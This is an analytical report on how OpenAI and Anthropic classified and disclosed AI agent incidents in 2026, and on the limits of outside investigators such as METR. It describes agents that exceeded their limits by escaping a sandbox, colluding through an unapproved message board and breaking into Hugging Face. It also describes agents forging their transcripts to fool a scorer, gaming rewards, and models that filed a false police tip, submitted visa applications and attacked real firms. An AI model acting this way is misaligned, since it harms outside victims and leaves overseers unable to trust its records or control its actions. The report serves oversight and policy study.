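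The answer is much weaker for loss of control. Apart from its thresholds for self-improvement, the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this risk, so readers can't infer the missing tier from anything OpenAI published under that framework. OpenAI did describe most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also wrote that it was already estimating the severity and probability of these risks, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model.

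Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on how one reads these passages. OpenAI described the tiers and said that it uses them, but it never explicitly promised to publish a tier for every model. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. A larger penalty might not help much if companies responded by promising less, because there would be fewer commitments to enforce.

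Without a published tier for Astra, later incidents are also harder to classify. In OpenAI's first tier for loss of control, a model deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting. In the second, it can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning. If OpenAI had publicly put Astra in the first tier and the model later hid its actions without any prompting, the incident would contradict the published judgment, and OpenAI would have to explain the contradiction. Because OpenAI published no tier, its staff can classify the same incident as routine without contradicting the company's public statements.

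## How AI companies classified their own incidents in 2026

Frontier developers' safety frameworks rarely name the person who must classify an unexpected incident. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, whoever happened to see the evidence made that decision. As far as OpenAI's own account shows, nobody treated its agents' behaviour as a sign of misalignment until after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff examined their incidents more deliberately but still changed their minds about what had gone wrong.

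### The decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox with no direct internet access, although agents could fetch software packages from a shared storage service. In May, agents in separate training runs had begun leaving each other notes on this service, for example to ask for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board, and by 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet.

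The table follows the company's judgments from then on, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Who decided | What they knew | What they treated it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent had used the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say, and describes no response |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the internal network and using the storage service as a message board and a route to other systems | Part of a hacking test, which could continue |
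| 5–6 July | Incident responders and the leaders above them | Agents had taken administrator control of the storage service | A security breach to repair |
| 7 July | OpenAI doesn't say | The repairs were in place | Safe enough to resume cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | OpenAI doesn't say | Hugging Face had announced a security incident | A possible threat to OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Incident responders | An alert pointed to unusual activity in an ExploitGym run | Unexpected model behaviour, unconnected with Hugging Face |
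| 20 July | Incident responders, with Hugging Face's help | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | A probable attack by OpenAI's own agents |

The late-May judgment is hard to assess because OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did with the observation. An agent that gets onto the internet during training could be a minor oddity or a warning sign, depending on how often it happens, and one team probably couldn't tell which.

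The decision on 27 June is easier to assess because the responders had the important facts. They presumably let the run continue because agents in a hacking test are expected to hack.

What the responders knew apparently did not reach senior management. On 6 July, nine days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone hid the board from them. A responder who thinks a test can continue has little reason to report it to senior management, so in practice the decision to let the test continue also meant that it was not escalated.

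The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator control of the storage service the day before the alert and created a lasting account there. The agents kept that control for nine days, until their own traffic overwhelmed the service and a new alert led responders to the account.

OpenAI's staff then handled the incident competently as a security breach. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's developer about the flaw. These repairs did not address the agents' readiness to look for another route. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

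The May sighting may have mattered more than it seemed at the time. The model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced improvised communication and made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later. A missed alarm during training can therefore make a problem worse, because the model may keep learning from it.

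Hugging Face announced its security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, while following up a separate alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could easily have linked the agents to the attack on its own.

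OpenAI informed Hugging Face that same day, disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

### How OpenAI classified the agents' behaviour afterwards

OpenAI now calls the behaviour misaligned, but attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal.

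Its own figures make these ingredients look fairly common. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 (22%) of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply.

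The combination may still have been rare. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software in its products can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. That should reassure customers, but it matters less for deciding whether the incident is catastrophic-relevant, because developers also run powerful models internally without those protections, as OpenAI did here.

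Much of this evidence was in OpenAI's training records before the break-in, but nobody had looked for it in this way. The company had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less during training and testing.

### New rules for pausing and escalating

OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity.

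In June, tests continued by default, but under the new rule a severe alert stops a test unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong.

The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, though. The responders attributed the alert to a hacking test, but it was still true, because agents were scanning the network. If staff treat an alert as false once they have explained it, they can still let the test continue.

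OpenAI plans to address this problem more directly with severity triggers. It is adding a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan that lists behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The responders had seen such coordination on 27 June, so a trigger like this would probably have brought the message board to their leaders' attention before the tests resumed.

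OpenAI also intends to specify who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. When it published the technical report, it was still drafting the triggers and these decision rights. The report described no process for reviewing alerts that staff had dismissed.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company developed its searches for this kind of behaviour partly by studying this incident, so the estimate is better evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat than that it would catch something unfamiliar.

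### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

Anthropic's first three incidents were quite different. One involved Mythos 5's malicious package. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

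On 30 July, Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to an operational failure, but it also published evidence against that classification, so a careful reader could have questioned it that day. Opus 4.7 identified the system it was attacking as real in all four of its runs and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

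A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic re-ran the models and, on 9 September, reversed its July judgment. It conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

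The re-runs also gave new evidence about the other two models. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped its attack, but in most re-runs that model kept attacking, so the earlier result may have been luck. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better than before, because it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic blamed the July mistake on its wish to disclose quickly. It had published within a week of starting its review, before it finished the re-runs and the analysis of the models' internal activity. This reasonably explains why it didn't have the September evidence in July, but it explains less well why the diagnosis was so confident, since Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 had already shown that models don't always put their thinking into words. The company could have published the facts just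 as quickly and left the cause open.

Some of the September classification is open to challenge too. Anthropic maintains that the incidents aren't a new kind of misalignment, because it had seen milder versions in earlier models. But a known problem that is much worse than expected can be just as catastrophic-relevant as a new one, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. It had also made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

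Anthropic's automated monitors flag training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn, if a model can cheat in them or can't solve them honestly. The company's August post also says that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. By the spring, problems were appearing faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments.

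These were defects in training rather than AI incidents, but the reviewers' job was much like that of OpenAI's on-call staff. Anthropic doesn't report how many correct warnings the reviewers dismissed. It says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### A false police tip and 20 visa applications

A month after reclassifying the break-ins, Anthropic disclosed more cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged all of them "significantly less severe" than the break-ins and said they had minimal real-world impact.

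Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model came across a police form about an unsolved killing and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip went to spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

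Anthropic pointed to a gap in the instructions, which told the model not to submit anything destructive but did not forbid submitting forms. This gap explains why the model used the form, but not why it posed as a witness. As in July, Anthropic's first explanation emphasised the test's set-up. The low rating is easier to defend this time, because a made-up tip from a model doing random web tasks is weak evidence of a tendency that could lead to mass harm.

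The public learned of the visa applications from the government. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cite a State Department official who said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 non-immigrant visa applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. In its report, Anthropic did not name the agencies involved, partly at their request.

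The White House's task force on AI called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic compared the incidents with its earlier ones from an alignment and security perspective, while the task force was concerned with what a company's software had done to public bodies. A form can matter a lot to the agency that receives it even if the developer learns little from it about catastrophic risk.

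Anthropic also responded more strongly than one might expect from its rating, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

The October cases also show a limit of Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery of the police tip to 28 September, nearly three weeks after Anthropic reported the scan's results. Either the scan did not cover that transcript or it did not detect this kind of behaviour.

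### How long companies took to tell the victims

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the company told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one victim |
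| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

In most of these cases, the company took longer to find the incident than to tell the victim once it had found it. The police tip went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for 72 days, and the company told the police at most 11 days after finding it. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress also noted that the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months. Biased classification can't explain these delays, because nobody had yet noticed anything to classify, but a developer's incentives could affect how hard it looks for incidents.

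The Medicare case had the longest known delay between discovery and notification. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the agency 29 days later.

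According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A full account is more useful to a victim than a vague warning, but the weakness the agent had found remained open while OpenAI waited. In September, while OpenAI excused its late warning this way, Anthropic excused a wrong diagnosis by saying it had wanted to disclose quickly. Both companies could have sent the victims a short factual notice immediately and a diagnosis later.

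OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role in the break-in on the day it discovered that role. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI would have had little chance of keeping its part quiet. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and neither had the two of Anthropic's first victims that the company could reach. Anthropic contacted those two within three days, which shows that a developer can quickly notify a victim that hasn't noticed an incident.

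The way OpenAI described the Medicare incident also slowed the response. It emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address where the public can report weaknesses in the agency's systems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency would probably have responded sooner if OpenAI had told senior officials that an AI agent had broken into a government system.

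The Australian government was also slow to escalate the incident. After OpenAI's email, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. Staff at Services Australia reasonably spent part of that time confirming that the vulnerability was real, but the people most likely to recognise a new kind of AI incident were among the last to hear of it.

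Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It then told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### Why the first judgments were too mild

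Most of the corrections that OpenAI and Anthropic published treated an incident as more serious than before. Anthropic also revised a broader risk assessment after the lapse in its biological weapons filters, raising its estimate of the risk that its models had posed in February from very low to low, The Next Web reports.

Biased judges would produce this pattern, but neutral judges might too. If staff stop a test because of an alarming log and then find a harmless explanation, the company usually has nothing to publish. Outsiders therefore hear about missed alarms that somebody later corrected, but rarely about false alarms.

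Anthropic's July report is the best evidence of bias. The company described how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and most of the differences made Anthropic look better. For example, it had found the incidents through its own review, and its newest model had stopped by itself. Anthropic also chose the diagnosis that reflected better on its product, blaming a misconfigured test rather than a misaligned model, which would be harder to fix.

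However, nobody forced Anthropic to search its records, and it overturned its own diagnosis within six weeks. It also reports that in February it discarded three days of training on another model, Mythos Preview, after the model began gaming its rewards and writing notes to a reviewer who often didn't exist. Staff who always preferred the convenient reading probably wouldn't have done that. Anthropic told this story after the July incidents, when it had an interest in looking careful, but discarding the training was a real sacrifice. This is compatible with the sincere, moderate bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors, who leaned towards their client without abandoning their standards.

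Confusion about categories seems to explain OpenAI's decision on 27 June better than bias does. The on-call responders probably had little personal stake in the test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. The responders were handling a security alert, and by security standards it is normal for a hacking test to produce hacking activity.

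A lack of expertise probably contributed. Security staff can trace how an agent moves through a network, but they may not know why it matters that agents in separate tests have started to cooperate. OpenAI now says that recognising such behaviour can require alignment, safety and security specialists together. Alignment researchers may also have been harder to consult because 27 June was a Saturday. A lack of expertise explains Anthropic's July mistake much less well, because Anthropic had plenty of relevant expertise but had not yet had time to use it.

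These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem on 27 June was confusion or missing expertise, clear triggers and an on-call alignment researcher might have solved it. In that case, moving the decision to an independent body might have helped little. An outside assessor would also have needed to be available that weekend, with access to the logs. Anthropic's July diagnosis was less urgent, so someone independent could have reviewed it before publication without delaying the notices to victims.

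Hindsight makes all these decisions look worse, but OpenAI's on-call staff didn't need to foresee the attack on Hugging Face to know that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had approved. Pausing the test could have been the better decision even if a break-in was unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 200 similar alerts led to a break-in costing $50 million, and that a $100,000 pause would have prevented it. The expected loss from continuing would have been $250,000, more than the pause would have cost.

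The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a rough comparison, because it had no AI product to protect when it classified its own July incident. Liu and Gold report that AISI stressed the severity of the model's deception from the start. Anthropic didn't call its own incidents serious until September. AISI's independence may partly explain the difference, but its incident was also easier to classify. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so it couldn't blame the behaviour on a misconfiguration, and the fake identities were obvious.

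Almost all of this evidence comes from two companies' accounts of themselves. OpenAI prepared its response with outside lawyers and doesn't name the people who made the important decisions. METR's investigators could check some of the models' behaviour, but they started from incidents the companies had already identified. Other developers may have had fewer incidents, searched less thoroughly or disclosed less, and it's impossible to tell which from their silence.

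Even the 27 June decision is public only because the agents reached Hugging Face two weeks later. Otherwise, it would probably have remained a closed alert in OpenAI's records.

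## What outside investigators could and could not judge

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Their investigation is the main outside check on the companies' accounts of their 2026 incidents, and the best test so far of whether an independent assessor could classify AI incidents. The investigators learned a lot about what the agents did in six days at OpenAI, but several of the questions that matter most for classification were off limits.

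### Six days at OpenAI

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack ended. Its investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and from a copy of the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

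Their findings suggested that the break-in was much more organised than a few agents leaving a test environment. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would help the group but could ruin the recruits' own tasks.

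Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into its target. Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, although OpenAI had never set one up.

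The same belief led agents to try to falsify their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, they made the record show a false result for a command. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, such as one in which a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to fool the scorer, and the investigators rarely saw them try to deceive people. Even so, agents were learning to change the records that anyone classifying incidents relies on.

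The investigators found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted one. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. There were a few exceptions, such as an agent that vetoed a plan to email a real account owner because it considered this social engineering.

These findings bear directly on whether the incident was catastrophic-relevant, but none of the seven questions in the agreement was about how serious it was. One of the investigators, giving a personal view, called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

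### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement therefore excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The on-call decision of 27 June fell within the investigation period, but none of the seven questions covered decisions by OpenAI's staff.

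The investigators also did not examine three topics that matter even more for classification: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had listed all three in its own proposal for such investigations.

At OpenAI's request, the agreement let the investigators examine whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour, a question that was not in METR's proposal. The question was reasonable, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But it allowed the investigators to consider a reason to find the incident less alarming, when the agreement omitted questions that could have made it more alarming. The omissions may have been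 partly practical, since six days would not have been enough to trace the behaviour back through training.

### How more records changed the account

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To gauge how much activity this selection missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

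OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

The new records changed the investigators' account of the incident as well as the totals. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and they did not yet know that agents had successfully falsified records, because their earlier search for deception had missed it. They had also misread "PHASEONE" on the message board as a project stage, when it referred to an agent, usually one of the main organisers. If they had stopped after the two planned days, they would probably have described a milder incident.

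OpenAI deserves some credit for this. The investigators had offered to publish with the incomplete records if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI at first accepted because collecting more would take time. It changed its mind after seeing how much was missing. Another developer might have kept to the agreement and let the milder account be published.

A developer's selection of records can evidently mislead an assessor without anyone intending it. The investigators discovered the problem only because they could sample from the whole message board. An assessor who receives a bundle of relevant files does not have that access.

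### Using an involved model to read the logs

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even if the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person working full-time would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and read the message board entries and extracts those agents selected, along with some random samples.

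GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. As an analyst it made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

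The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They also think the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. A company's own staff have the same problem, since Anthropic used Claude to review transcripts of Claude. An outside assessor could use a model from a different developer, which would be less likely to share the tendencies of the models under investigation. However, a company might refuse to give a rival's model access to its logs.

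### What METR thinks an investigation needs

The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such cases at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a May report.

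An investigation should first establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It should also find out whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have gone further in other circumstances. It should then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR wants much more access for this than its investigators had at OpenAI.

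| What METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly all the relevant agents' transcripts by the third visit, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
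| Searches of training data for similar incidents | No search, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The most serious limitation was probably that METR couldn't re-run the main model at OpenAI with altered evidence. Anthropic reversed its July diagnosis of its own incidents after doing this with its models. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution against further harm, but it prevented the most informative experiment.

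The proposal also depends on someone deciding which incidents are most serious. If the company decides alone, the assessor will not be able to examine incidents that the company's staff dismissed, even if they are in the log.

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's break-ins. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report on them, so outsiders cannot yet compare METR's view with Anthropic's first or second diagnosis.

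### METR's reviews of companies' own judgments

METR has more of a record of checking companies' broader risk assessments. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or parts of them. Anthropic writes an argument about how dangerous its models are, and METR examines it and publishes its opinion.

The May 2026 review covered Anthropic's assessment of the risk from models automating AI research. METR (2026) published two versions, one of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to its report. METR promised a further update if Anthropic's final text differed in a way that affected its opinions. METR could not require the changes, but a company that ignored a reviewer's published expectations would face pressure to explain why. This suggests that an assessor who can only comment might still influence a classification.

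METR based these reviews partly on non-public evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The internal review is especially useful to an outsider because it can show where the company's staff had doubts.

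Companies' monitoring systems have fared less well under outside examination. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same to OpenAI's, with similar results. This is another reason to be cautious about OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face agents a day early.

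In November, METR judged how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The size of that speedup could determine whether the company crosses a threshold in its safety framework. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might have reached different conclusions from it. Because they can't see it, they have to decide how much to trust METR.

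### What embedded assessors may do

Each of these investigations and reviews covered a limited subject and period. An embedded assessor could in principle see an incident before anyone has classified it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The message boards that appeared during training in May support this. Apollo, a safety research organisation, was working to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

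Anthropic and OpenAI announced embedded assessors in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. OpenAI's terms vary between assessors. Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

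| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve the individual staff that Transluce sends |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic's chief executive described a broad role, which includes checking commitments and reporting incidents | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access |
| Who can remove material from reports? | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
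| Can the assessor disclose the effect of redactions? | METR could in its November assessment | Apollo and Transluce can |
| Who makes the official classification? | Anthropic, which says the safety of its models remains its responsibility | OpenAI, though Transluce can take concerns to a board committee |

The assessors can publish an opinion that an incident was serious, but the companies don't have to adopt it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't block METR's reports. This is valuable because a company that has called an incident routine would find it awkward if assessors it had invited disagreed in public. But the company would still decide most of an incident's consequences, such as whether to halt a test or delay a release.

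OpenAI has other ways to limit or delay what the public learns. Its protocols include disclosure periods, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but they make less sense for a disagreement about how serious an incident was, because the company has nothing to fix.

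Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule in July would have kept most of METR's findings secret, because an internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Many of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened in testing or training, so this restriction covers the models that most need outside scrutiny.

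Apollo faces a different restriction, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had wrongly dismissed an alert. If the records were unclear and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

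Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the directors will have a source of information other than the company's executives.

The other is in OpenAI's plan for METR. Mowshowitz quotes the company's statement that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run and sample its training and monitoring records. An assessor who can do this might find an incident that staff had dismissed or never noticed. However, the plan covers only one training run, which OpenAI chose.

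### Are the restrictions acceptable?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of this. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but still welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

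The investigators of the Hugging Face attack similarly think their own work sets "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of misalignment incidents. There is a good argument for this view, since OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. Without their work, the public would have had only the company's account of the agents' behaviour. METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

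But a precedent can also establish that the company sets the dates, agrees on the questions with the investigators and edits the report. OpenAI limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators had used more than a hundred in their private version. The next developer could point to these terms as normal, even if its incident was worse.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the assessor as well as the terms. He argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the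 audit.

The point about authority is correct, and the social ties could matter too. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers who had met the person they were advising seemed to lean further towards that person's side. But METR has published findings unfavourable to its hosts, including the vulnerabilities in both companies' monitors and Anthropic's removal of most of the key evidence from its November assessment. The field is also so small that a rule against social ties might exclude most of the people who can read an agent's logs.

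### Money, staff and goodwill

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It doesn't take payment for its assessments, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over the previous six months. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, although OpenAI will cover computing costs. Donations avoid the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, where the audited plants paid their auditors. But donors can lose interest, and few organisations could raise as much as METR has.

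Anthropic is also trying a commercial model. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. This would greatly enlarge the field. However, Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want people to see AI as safe. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

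Goodfire's position at OpenAI is even more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like technical help than a check on OpenAI.

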